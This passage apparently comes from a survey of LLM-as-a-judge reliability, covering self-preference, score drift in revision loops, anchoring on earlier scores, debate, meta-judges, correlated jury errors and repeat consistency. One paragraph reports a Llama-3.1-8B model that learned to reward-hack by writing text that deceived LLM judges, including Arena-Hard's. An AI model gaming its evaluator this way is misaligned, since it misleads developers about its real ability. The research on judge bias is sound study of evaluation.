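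The two explanations have the same effect on a ranking of models but call for different remedies, since hiding the author's name does not remove a preference for the author's style. When Chen's team had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, the self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Style may explain much of the original figure, although rewriting by one strong model could also have made the answers more equal in quality.

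Yang's team tested its own remedy on four models with high self-preference. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the verdict. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so if the average weights the models equally, the other three fell by an average of about 19%.

### How a small preference can accumulate

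A preference has larger effects when a process applies it repeatedly. This can happen when a model revises its text using its own scores, a judge sees the scores from earlier rounds, or a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts. Researchers have studied all three loops on translations, summaries, medical questions and similar material, but not on arguments.

An invented example shows how selection alone can produce a drift. A model writes four drafts of a petition for speed cameras, and a judge keeps the best. The judge's score is

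score = quality + 0.3 × style

where "style" is how closely the draft resembles the judge's own writing. Quality and style are independent, follow bell curves and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of four random draws from such a curve is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.044, so the expected gains in the winning draft are

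quality: 1.03 / 1.044 ≈ 0.99

style: 0.3 × 1.03 / 1.044 ≈ 0.30

If the model now writes four new drafts based on the winner and the judge chooses again, both gains repeat. After five rounds, style has risen by about 1.5 standard deviations and quality by about 4.9. The text has drifted, but the judge is no more biased than at the start, since its weight on style is still 0.3.

The drift accumulates only if new drafts inherit the winner's style and vary around it as widely as before, and if nothing pulls the style back. If the model started afresh each time, style would be 0.30 above average in every round. If drafts kept half of the winner's extra style, it would level off at about 0.59. The example also assumes that quality improves by a full standard deviation each round, which can't continue forever. Once the drafts no longer differ in quality, the judge can choose only by style, and style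 then rises by 1.03 a round instead of 0.30.

### A model that revises by its own scores

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this loop. It tested six models, including GPT-4 and the first Gemini, all now long out of date. Each model translated texts into English from Yoruba and three other languages, listed the errors in its translation, and revised it. The model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the current translation, and it repeated the process for up to ten rounds. Scores ran from −25 to 0, and the model deducted five points for a major error and one for a minor error.

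GPT-4 first translated a phrase about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". A human and GPT-4 both scored this translation −11. The second revision still described four rats that had developed diabetes, but now called them "non-diabetic". The human again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

A graduate student scored samples of the Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. GPT-4's average overestimate of its own work rose from 8.1 points to 14.6, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. GPT-3.5's rose only from 19.6 to 21.9, but it had little room to rise further on a 25-point scale. The translations had not measurably improved, although an automatic measure showed gains in fluency, as the invented example predicts once quality stops rising.

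The rule for keeping revisions complicates the result because it never lets a model's score for its current text fall. If the quality stays the same, the overestimate must therefore grow, even when the model's scoring errors are random. The same problem affects another experiment in the study, in which three models used their own scores to choose the best of several translations. LLaMA2-7B's overestimate rose from 8.75 points with one candidate to 20.9 with 32, without any revision or training. Even a judge with no preference for any kind of text, whose random errors vary as much as the candidates' quality, would overrate the winner of four candidates by about 0.73 standard deviations and the winner of 32 by about 1.46.

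Having each model choose among another model's translations would show how much of the growth depends on authorship. Xu and colleagues came closest to this when they had the models paraphrase translations by a separate program. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations, but they underrated their own paraphrases less, even though the paraphrases were worse.

The models' revisions improved and the overestimates shrank when the feedback came from an outside program that had access to the correct translation and listed the errors. A model revising an argument has no correct version to compare it with, so the feedback would have to come from people or from another judge with its own preferences.

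### A judge that sees earlier scores

Software that sends a text back for revision often keeps a record of earlier attempts, and the judge may see it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this record affects the next score. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts (summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers) from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt had no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third added an attempt number and an earlier score. The team drew that earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. The experiment used 192,000 model calls.

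With the full history, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 gave one summary an average score of 4.25 without a history and 3.82 with one. A pipeline that rejected this summary once by mistake would probably reject it again, even if the text stayed the same.

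It is less clear whether the earlier score itself acts as the anchor. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when it included the full history. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, so the drop may have come from the information that the text had failed before. On the summary, though, each extra point in the earlier score added about 0.27 to the new one.

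These patterns have different consequences over many rounds. If 0.27 of every error carried over to the next score, a one-point mistake would shrink to 0.27 points and then to 0.07. A fixed penalty for having failed before would return in every round without growing. Kapetanovic and colleagues measured only one step, so their result shows that a mistake can persist but doesn't show that it grows. They also used only low earlier scores, and high ones might raise the next score instead.

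A judge can reasonably use a real earlier score, because the score is evidence about the text. The prompt presented the random scores as real. The error arises when someone counts the old and new scores as two independent opinions.

The study also tested classification, using 441 marketing messages that humans had labeled as breaking or not breaking content rules. On the 222 messages that an older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it judged them afresh and 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. On the other 219, seeing a deliberately wrong label made GPT-4.1 adopt that label for 17 of the 167 messages it had otherwise classified correctly.

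Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the history removed the average loss of accuracy on those 219 messages but did not reduce the fall in its scores for the summary. Asking it to reason step by step increased that fall from 0.43 points to 0.63. Leaving the history out of the prompt avoids the problem.

### A model trained on a judge's verdicts

Training on a judge's scores can build the judge's preferences into the model that writes. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to answer medical and scientific questions. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B, checked each answer against a list of criteria. An answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded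 the results.

More accurate judging did not always produce a better model. The team compared judges that marked each criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10, measuring accuracy against the majority view of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, but the models trained on ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, by about one point out of 100 on average. With Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three settings, but the models trained on them did better in only three of eight comparisons.

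One reason is that the model learns only from differences in reward among the eight answers, so it learns nothing from a question when the judge rewards all eight equally, however accurate the verdicts are. Ratings produced fewer of these ties. The kind of error also matters because a judge biased towards a style rewards the model every time it uses that style, while random errors partly cancel out over thousands of questions.

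Zhang and colleagues also used judges without any training, to select the best of several finished answers. The selected answer scored 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge chose from four, and 17.2 points higher when it chose from 40. In the invented example, choosing from 40 would also give about twice the gain of choosing from four. But GPT-OSS-120B, the final grader, belongs to the same family as one of the judges and may have similar biases. If a grader used the same formula as the judge in the example, the measured gain would be 1.07 for each best-of-four choice, and 0.09 of that (8%) would come from style. The study did not measure whether any bias grew during training.

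*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a model can learn to exploit its judge. The study used GPT-OSS-120B's preferences to train smaller judges, then used these to train other models. Training with judges that didn't reason before giving a verdict easily led to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task well. Judges that reasoned seemed to do better, since the resulting models also scored highly with GPT-OSS-120B. But a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way earned its high scores by writing text that deceived LLM judges, including those used in Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. A high score from a second LLM is therefore weak evidence that training with the first taught the model anything useful.

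The closest result for arguments is that belief bias in Tülu 3 grew during DPO, but Zahraei and colleagues did not feed a judge's verdicts back to the model over several rounds. To test this feedback loop, researchers could train a model to write arguments that a particular judge prefers, then have people compare its arguments from before and after training. Having people rate cogency and effectiveness separately would show whether the model had learned to reason better or only to match the judge's preferences in writing.

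## When several models judge together: debate, meta-judges and juries

Developers can have several models judge the same texts so that one model's preferences don't decide every verdict. In a debate, models criticise each other's verdicts and revise their own. A meta-judge reads the verdicts of other judges, then selects one or writes its own. In a jury, several judges vote separately and the majority decides. These methods help only if the models correct each other's mistakes more often than they share or spread them.

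In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how debate and meta-judging affect biases that single judges already have. They used pairs of general answers rather than arguments. They took 480 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of questions on writing, mathematics, coding and other subjects, and 439 from a dataset that Ye and colleagues had built from human preferences. The four models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. All four are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

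### A judge and its critic

The debates had two participants and ran as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and both answers, explains its view and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. This is round 0, which is the same as ordinary judging by one model.
2. The critic reads the same material and the judge's evaluation. Its prompt asks for at least two criticisms, one of the reasoning and one of the scores, and encourages a different verdict. The critic also gives its own scores.
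3. The judge reads the criticism and either keeps or revises its scores.
4. The exchange continues for three rounds. Only the judge's scores count towards the verdict.

In the speed-camera example, the judge might first give the argument from a first-hand case a 5 and the argument from crash figures an 8. The critic might object that the judge undervalued the first-hand case and propose 7 for both. The judge could then keep its scores, narrow the gap or reverse it.

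To measure a bias, Ma's team ran each debate with the original prompt and again with a changed prompt that both models saw. They then calculated the consistency rate:

CR = (1/*N*) Σ 1(*y*<sub>i</sub> = *y*′<sub>i</sub>)

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the original verdict on pair *i*, *y*′<sub>i</sub> is the verdict after the change, and *N* is the number of pairs. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. If 400 of 480 verdicts stay the same, the rate is 0.83.

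The last column below shows how much this rate fell from round 0 to round 1, averaged over both datasets and nine combinations of judge and critic.

| Bias | Change to the prompt | Fall after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The two answers swap places | 9.4 points |
| Verbosity | A longer version replaces the second answer | 8.4 points |
| Bandwagon | A sentence claims that most people prefer one of the answers | 4.4 points |
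| Chain-of-thought | The models must first work through the question themselves | 11.1 points |

The consistency rate fell in all 72 comparisons. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on the MT-Bench pairs, its position consistency dropped from 0.821 to 0.715 after one round and was 0.717 after three. The Qwen judge's position consistency fell from 0.772 to 0.594 when DeepSeek-V3 was its critic. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate sharply amplifies bias in the first round and that further rounds do not reverse the increase.

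### Amplified bias or added noise

The consistency rate alone can't support that conclusion, because it counts every changed verdict, whatever the reason for the change. Suppose a judge has no preference for either position and gives its usual verdict on each pair in 90% of runs. Two independent runs then match with probability

0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82

If debate makes the judge less steady, so that it gives its usual verdict in only 83% of runs, the rate becomes

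0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72

These are almost exactly DeepSeek-V3's rates before and after the first round, but this imaginary judge has no position bias. (Allowing for ties lowers both figures slightly.) Bias alone could also produce a score of 0.72, if a judge always gave the same verdict on the same prompt but picked whichever answer came first in 28% of pairs. Some real judges come close to this. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992, and also one of the largest position biases.

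Two features of Ma's study fit the noise explanation. The chain-of-thought change came with the largest fall, even though it favours neither answer. The critic also had to object even when the first verdict was good, which could change close verdicts in either direction.

However, Ma's team set the temperature to 0.01, so identical runs vary little. Even at this temperature, a judge can be sensitive to trivial changes in its input. Swapping the answers changes the judge's first explanation, the critic responds to that explanation, and the judge then responds to the critic. A small difference in wording could grow over this exchange without favouring either position.

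Statistical tests in the appendices to *Judging with Many Minds* show that the fall between rounds is real but do not identify its cause. The appendices report no rerun of an unchanged debate. Ye and colleagues, whose measure Ma's team adopted, did rerun single judges with nothing changed. They call the measure Ma's team adopted the "robustness rate" and reserve "consistency rate" for the share of verdicts that stay the same in such a rerun. On the same 439 pairs, at a temperature of 0.7, their six judges repeated between 86% and 93% of their verdicts.

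GPT-4-Turbo kept 81.8% of its verdicts after a swap but only 85.6% in the control, where nothing changed, so the swap added about four points of instability. The older ChatGPT model kept 56.6% after a swap and 90.6% without one, which is strong evidence that order mattered.

To find out whether debate makes a judge more sensitive to order in particular, researchers would need to repeat each debate unchanged and also with a harmless edit, such as a reworded instruction. The edit is needed because identical prompts at a temperature of 0.01 may produce nearly identical debates. Debate has this effect if it lowers consistency more after a swap in order than after a harmless edit.

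Researchers should also count how many of the changed verdicts favour each position. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes separate measures for how often a verdict survives a swap and how far the judge leans towards one position. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) had already listed leans towards the first and second answer separately. GPT-4o-mini, one of Ma's judges, probably has such a lean before any debate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Repeating that count after each round would show whether debate increases the lean.

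### A critic with no position bias

Ma's team also tried a critic with no position bias. They made it by applying a method called PINE to Qwen1.5-32B, an older model. PINE changes how a model processes the two answers so that their order cannot affect its output.

| Position consistency on the 439 preference pairs | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0.793 | 0.823 |
| One round with a copy of itself | 0.663 | 0.713 |
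| One round with the PINE critic | 0.786 | 0.781 |
| Three rounds with the PINE critic | 0.815 | 0.788 |

Both judges were much more consistent when they debated the PINE critic than when they debated a copy of themselves. Compared with no debate, GPT-4o-mini gained about two points with the PINE critic and Llama lost three and a half. On the MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o-mini gained about four points and Llama about one.

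The critic's lack of position bias may not explain the improvement over ordinary debate. Qwen1.5 was weaker than the other models, and a judge that ignores a weak critic will mostly keep its first verdict, so its consistency would stay close to the level without debate. Meta-judges chose Qwen1.5's verdicts less often than random selection would. A critic that gives the same opinion in both orders could also make the judge more consistent, even if the opinion is poor. Ma's team would need to run the same debates with an unmodified Qwen1.5 critic to separate the effect of PINE from the effect of a weaker critic.

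### A strict and a lenient judge of essays

Better evidence that debate can increase a bias comes from student essays. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had six models score 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5 on content, organisation and expression. The content criteria include whether the evidence is sufficient and supports the claim, so they overlap with cogency. Two trained people had also scored each essay.

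In the main debate, Song's team told one copy of a model to be strict and another to be lenient. The two scored separately, then exchanged scores and reasons over four rounds, and the final score was the average of the two. The team also tested each role alone and a debate between two neutral judges. The error below is the root mean square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives extra weight to large misses.

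| Arrangement | Mean essay score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – |
| One judge, no special role | 3.35 | 0.64 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.97 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.58 |
| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 0.94 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 0.73 |

The debate ended with a score of 2.90, whereas balancing the two roles would have put it near their midpoint, 3.15. The gap below the human average therefore grew from 0.33 to 0.59 points. In the same experiment on 700 news summaries, it grew from 0.34 to 0.45. Noise alone would scatter the scores in both directions, so the debate amplified a bias and did not just make the scores less stable.

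The neutral debate serves as a control. Its scores were only 0.10 points below the single judge's on essays and slightly above them on summaries. Most of the harm therefore came from the roles, not the exchange. The critic's role in Ma's experiment was to find fault, so a neutral critic might have disturbed the verdicts less.

Song and colleagues call the result "strict-stance dominance" and note that the lenient role had only about a tenth of the strict role's effect. They measured both effects from the human scores, and the comparison depends on that baseline. Measured from the single judge's scores, the lenient role raised essay scores by 0.23 points and the strict role lowered them by 0.61. On summaries the two effects were about equal, at +0.29 and −0.26, although the single judge had already been prompted to be strict on summaries. The strict view still prevailed in the debates over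 summaries, so the relative strength of the two roles can't fully explain its dominance.

The instructions for revising scores may have contributed to the extra downward shift. In the essay debates, the lenient judge had to lower any score it had given without evidence, while the strict judge was told it "may raise" a score that was too harsh. The instructions for summaries were more even between the two roles, and the extra shift was about half as large.

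Agreement between the debaters did not indicate accuracy. The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B started a point apart on the essays and almost agreed after one round, but their scores were far below the human ones. When Song's team hid the scores and let the debaters exchange only reasons, the debaters agreed less and the average error rose from 0.94 to 1.04. So copying each other's numbers does not explain the low scores.

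### When a debate improves accuracy

Debate sometimes appears to improve accuracy considerably. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit from July 2026, had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds on LLMBar, 419 pairs of general answers designed to mislead judges. When the small Qwen3-1.7B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs of judges with similar ability gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

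The audit warns against crediting these gains to deliberation. When its software could not find a verdict in a model's first reply, it recorded "A". In later rounds, it kept the model's previous verdict instead. The audit did not save the replies or record how often this happened. Suppose 30% of the first replies were unreadable, and the default "A" was right half the time. If the model then gave readable verdicts on those pairs and was right 90% of the time, measured accuracy would rise by 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.50), or 12 percentage points, even if no model had persuaded another.

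A real gain could also come from the weaker judge adopting the stronger one's verdict. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 scored 89.7% together, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. On these figures, a developer would have done just as well using GLM-5.1 without the debate.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) argues more generally that debate does not improve accuracy on average. It describes debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. When several copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated which of two answers people preferred, their accuracy was 46.1% in the first round and 45.6% in the fifth. On a formal logic test, however, their accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a martingale.

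### Meta-judges that select or write a verdict

Ma and colleagues tested two versions of the meta-judge. In both, two to four models first judged the pair separately, and the meta-judge then read their scores and reasons in shuffled order. In "select" mode, it picked the best judgement, which became the final verdict. In "conclude" mode, it wrote its own judgement and scores.

GPT-4o-mini's position consistency on the preference pairs was 0.793 when it judged alone. When it read all four models' judgements, its consistency rose to 0.831 in select mode and 0.854 in conclude mode. The noise objection applies here too. An unbiased judge would show the same rise from 0.793 to 0.854 if it gave its usual verdict in 92% of runs instead of 88%. Reading four opinions could make a judge's verdicts vary less between runs without reducing any bias the four models share.

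Averaged over all biases, models and pool sizes, consistency was 1.4 points lower with meta-judging than when the same model judged alone, and position consistency was about the same. Ma's team ran 24 tests by mode, bias and pool size, and only one showed a significant improvement, for position in conclude mode with four judges (*p* = 0.046). About one result below 0.05 would be expected by chance alone in 24 tests. The difference between the two modes in the paper's appendix is 0.4 points and not significant, although the team describes conclude mode as better at reducing bias.

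Consistency is also a different goal from accuracy. Silva and colleagues describe a system in which several models score other judges' verdicts and discard those below a threshold. The system improved precision on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult problems, by more than 15%. But precision is measured only on the remaining verdicts, so a system can raise it by discarding hard cases, which someone would still have to judge in a debate competition or an essay exam.

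### How much nine votes are worth

Juries avoid the risk that one model talks another into an error. Their weakness is that the models may make the same errors without any contact. If the errors of *n* judges are independent and each has variance σ², the average of their votes has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors of every two judges have correlation *r*, the variance is

σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

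Setting this equal to σ²/*n*<sub>eff</sub> gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine votes with an error correlation (*r*) of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. A hundred such votes are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2.

The July 2026 audit measured this correlation for juries made of repeated votes by one model. On LLMBar it was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. If a judge is right 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. The formula used in the audit allows for correlation, and with *r* = 0.7 it gives only 71%. Its predictions typically missed the real accuracy of these juries by less than one point, while predictions that assumed independence missed by 8 or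 9.

The audit uses Qwen3-1.7B to illustrate the problem. The model's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It is a poor example because the model was usually wrong, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, a drop that the correlation between votes prevented.

Correlated errors can come from shared biases, which a majority vote preserves. In the audit's tests on LLMBar, swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts, more than twice the share for any MiniMax model. The audit also measured verbosity bias by padding answers with a fixed, harmless string of text. This bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

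### Judges from different companies

Using models from different developers to make errors more independent has worked less well than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This task is closer to judging an argument's logic than most tests of LLM judges are. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of the 1,000 items.

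The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. The jury was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone and about 94% expected if the judges had erred independently. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong, whereas almost none would have been if their errors were independent.

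Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority views, but this does not explain most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (about 0.44) than between models from different families (about 0.39). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46, and changing the wording or temperature made almost no difference.

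A jury can be useful even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied Kohli's formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product descriptions for online shops. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the jury was more accurate than any of its members. The formula measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how much the judges differ in accuracy. When one judge is much better than the others, the majority can outvote it, as probably happened in some of Kohli's tests. A developer also needs correct answers to find out which judge is best, and these are rarely available for arguments.

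Overlapping errors can also make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined ten openly available judges whose votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers, treating all 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result 79% of the time, while treating each pair as one observation gave one 52% of the time. It is easy to make the same mistake of counting every vote separately in a debate tournament where ten models score every speech.

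None of these juries judged the quality of arguments, but Ocampo and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate. The argument rankings of Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B had correlations of 0.477 and 0.466 with the human ranking and 0.82 with each other. The correlation that remains after removing what each shares with the human ranking is

(0.82 − 0.477 × 0.466) / √((1 − 0.477²)(1 − 0.466²)) ≈ 0.77

If this is treated as an error correlation, the two models together count as about 1.1 independent votes (2/1.77), and nine equally similar models would count as about 1.3. Not every difference from the human ranking is an error, but the two models differed from it in much the same way, so adding the second to a jury would have changed few verdicts.

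## Repeating and rewording the same judgement

A jury of similar models may be little better than one judge asked several times. Researchers can test a single judge's consistency by repeating a comparison with the same input, rewording the prompt while keeping the arguments in the same order, or swapping the order of the arguments while keeping the wording the same.

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | Why a verdict might change |
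|---|---|---|---|
| Identical repeat | Only the model's random draw | Arguments, wording and order | Noise |
| Reworded prompt | The wording of the instruction | Arguments, order and criterion | Dependence on wording, or noise |
| Swapped order | Which argument comes first | Arguments and wording | Dependence on order, or noise |

The identical repeat is the control for the other two. A reworded prompt must keep the original's meaning. "Which argument is stronger in logic?" and "Which argument is more convincing?" are different questions, so a judge that picks the speed-camera argument only for the second could be right both times.

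### Temperature

The result of an identical repeat depends on the temperature setting. Before answering, the model assigns each possible label *i* a number *z*<sub>i</sub>. At temperature *T*, it then chooses that label with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

Suppose the only labels are A and B, and the model's score (logit) for A is 0.5 higher than its score for B. The model then chooses A 62% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 92% of the time at 0.2. At 0, it always chooses A. Its preference for A is equally slight at all three temperatures, so a judge can give the same verdict three times at temperature 0 even if it only slightly prefers that verdict.

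In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes cite two earlier studies of this effect, including *Rating Roulette* (2025) by Haldar and Hockenmaier. Judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

### Three runs on the same arguments

Ocampo and colleagues repeated every comparison three times at temperature 1. They call the verdicts stable, reporting different labels in at most 7.75% of cases. That figure comes from their least stable set-up, Mistral-22B with solved examples, and counts only the pairs that received three different labels (A, B and Tie). In the same set-up, only two of the three runs agreed on another 57.14% of pairs, and all three agreed on 35.12%. The verdict therefore varied on almost two thirds of the pairs.

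A judge that tossed a coin between A and B would do better on the headline measure because it would never give three different labels, but its three verdicts would all match on only a quarter of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which was 0.16 for this set-up, is a better measure of the instability.

Most of the other set-ups were far more consistent. Llama-70B gave the same label all three times on every pair when it was shown solved examples, and on 95.1% of pairs when it wasn't. The main exceptions were Mistral-22B with the other two prompts, which gave three matching labels on 38% and 49% of pairs, and Mixtral-8x22B, which did so on 47% to 69%, depending on the prompt.

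The small models were the most stable. Mistral-7B repeated every label on all three dimensions and with all three prompts. Yet it agreed with the human choice on only 26.9% of pairs without examples and 22.4% with guiding questions, while random labels agreed on 35.8%. With solved examples, it reached 39.5%.

### Whether the three runs were independent

In 17 of the 36 set-ups, no label changed on any dimension. This would be remarkable if the models had drawn each answer afresh at temperature 1. Three runs over 13,952 pairs require 41,856 draws for each dimension. If a model departed from its usual label once in 1,000 draws, about 42 pairs would show a change. To have even a one-in-three chance of showing no change, it would have to depart less than about once in 40,000 draws, even though many of the pairs must have been close.

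The variation between dimensions is also odd. Olmo2-32B with solved examples gave the same label all three times on an average of 81.06% of pairs, with a standard deviation of 32.80 points across the dimensions. Since no dimension can exceed 100%, two dimensions must have had no changes, and the third must have had matching labels on only 43.2% of pairs. In five other set-ups, all the changes were in a single dimension too. Real differences between logic and rhetoric are unlikely to produce such a sharp divide.

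The runs may have shared a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random draws. With the same seed and prompts, a second run can reproduce the first. The differences between hardware set-ups fit this explanation. The small models ran on a single graphics processor, and 14 of their 15 set-ups repeated perfectly. The larger models could run on two or four processors, where exact reproduction is harder, and only three of their 21 set-ups repeated perfectly.

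This is an inference from the published totals. Ocampo's team has released its code and the models' outputs, which should show whether each run had its own seed. If the runs shared one, the result is little evidence of whether small models are more stable, and a majority vote over the three runs gives the same judgement as any one of them.

### How many repeats settle a verdict

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers to general questions 50 times each at temperature 1. Both answers in each pair were good, so the test was hard. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict. The figure was no more than about 5% for half of the questions, but exceeded 20% for more than a quarter.

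A single run matched the judge's 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90% and 11 runs to 95%. For the 15 questions whose verdicts changed most, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

Repeated votes help much less when a judge is nearly undecided. If it chooses one answer in 70% of runs, the majority of 11 independent runs will favour that answer 92% of the time. If it chooses the answer in 55% of runs, the majority of 11 will favour it only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 270 runs. There is little point in running that many, because a 55 to 45 split is better described as a tie than as a win for either answer.

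The 11 repeats show the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan calls the minority verdicts "incorrect", but no human judged these answers, so the minority may sometimes have been right.

The experiment also combines two of the three tests, because the order of the answers varied at random between runs. A judge that always picked the first answer would appear to change its verdict about half the time, even with no noise. GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for the first answer is also ambiguous, because it had written the answers labelled A. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result.

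Lowering the temperature to 0 cut the average share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining minority verdicts to small numerical differences in how the provider processes requests. On ten of the questions, he also tried a second prompt with a similar meaning. The majority winner changed in 5 of 20 cases, but the wording may not have caused all five changes. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and each majority came from only 20 runs, so close cases could have changed by chance.

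### Stable verdicts that depend on order

Norman's team ran a much larger study in March and April 2026, with 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. The team used three collections of general answers and set the temperature to 0. For 17 of the judges, it repeated each comparison in two of the collections three to five times in both orders. Test-retest reliability, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct.

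The two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench were Qwen 3 8B (0.992) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988). They also had the two largest position biases, 0.192 and 0.125, both above the team's limit of 0.10. Swapping the order of the answers changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts on MT-Bench and 36.7% on JudgeBench. Its verdicts hardly ever changed when the order stayed the same, so noise can't explain these changes. On JudgeBench, Qwen's kappa with the correct answers was only 0.289.

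The exact size of these biases is doubtful. The team defines position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer, with every pair judged in both orders. Let *a* be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and *b* the share on which it picks the second in both orders. On all other pairs it picks each position once, so without ties

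position bias = |*a* − *b*| / 2

and the share of verdicts that change after a swap is *a* + *b*. The bias therefore can't exceed half of that share, which for Qwen is 0.095. The published figure is twice as large.

Ties could cause this, because they count for neither position. A judge that favoured neither position but declared a tie in a quarter of comparisons would have a "bias" of |0.375 − 0.5|, or 0.125. The team may also have reported |*a* − *b*| without halving it. The biases would then be 0.096 and 0.063 by the stated definition, both under the limit of 0.10. The swap results still show that Qwen's verdicts depended heavily on order.

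Two strong judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer than 4% of their verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and about 2% on JudgeBench, although the average for all 17 judges rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench. A judge's rank could depend heavily on the benchmark. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench.

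### Length effects close to zero

The same study reports that the judges had almost no preference for longer answers. For each judge, the team correlated the verdict with the difference in length between the two answers, and all 21 correlations were below 0.011. They used one prompt and one collection, MT-Bench, and warn against applying the result to other settings.

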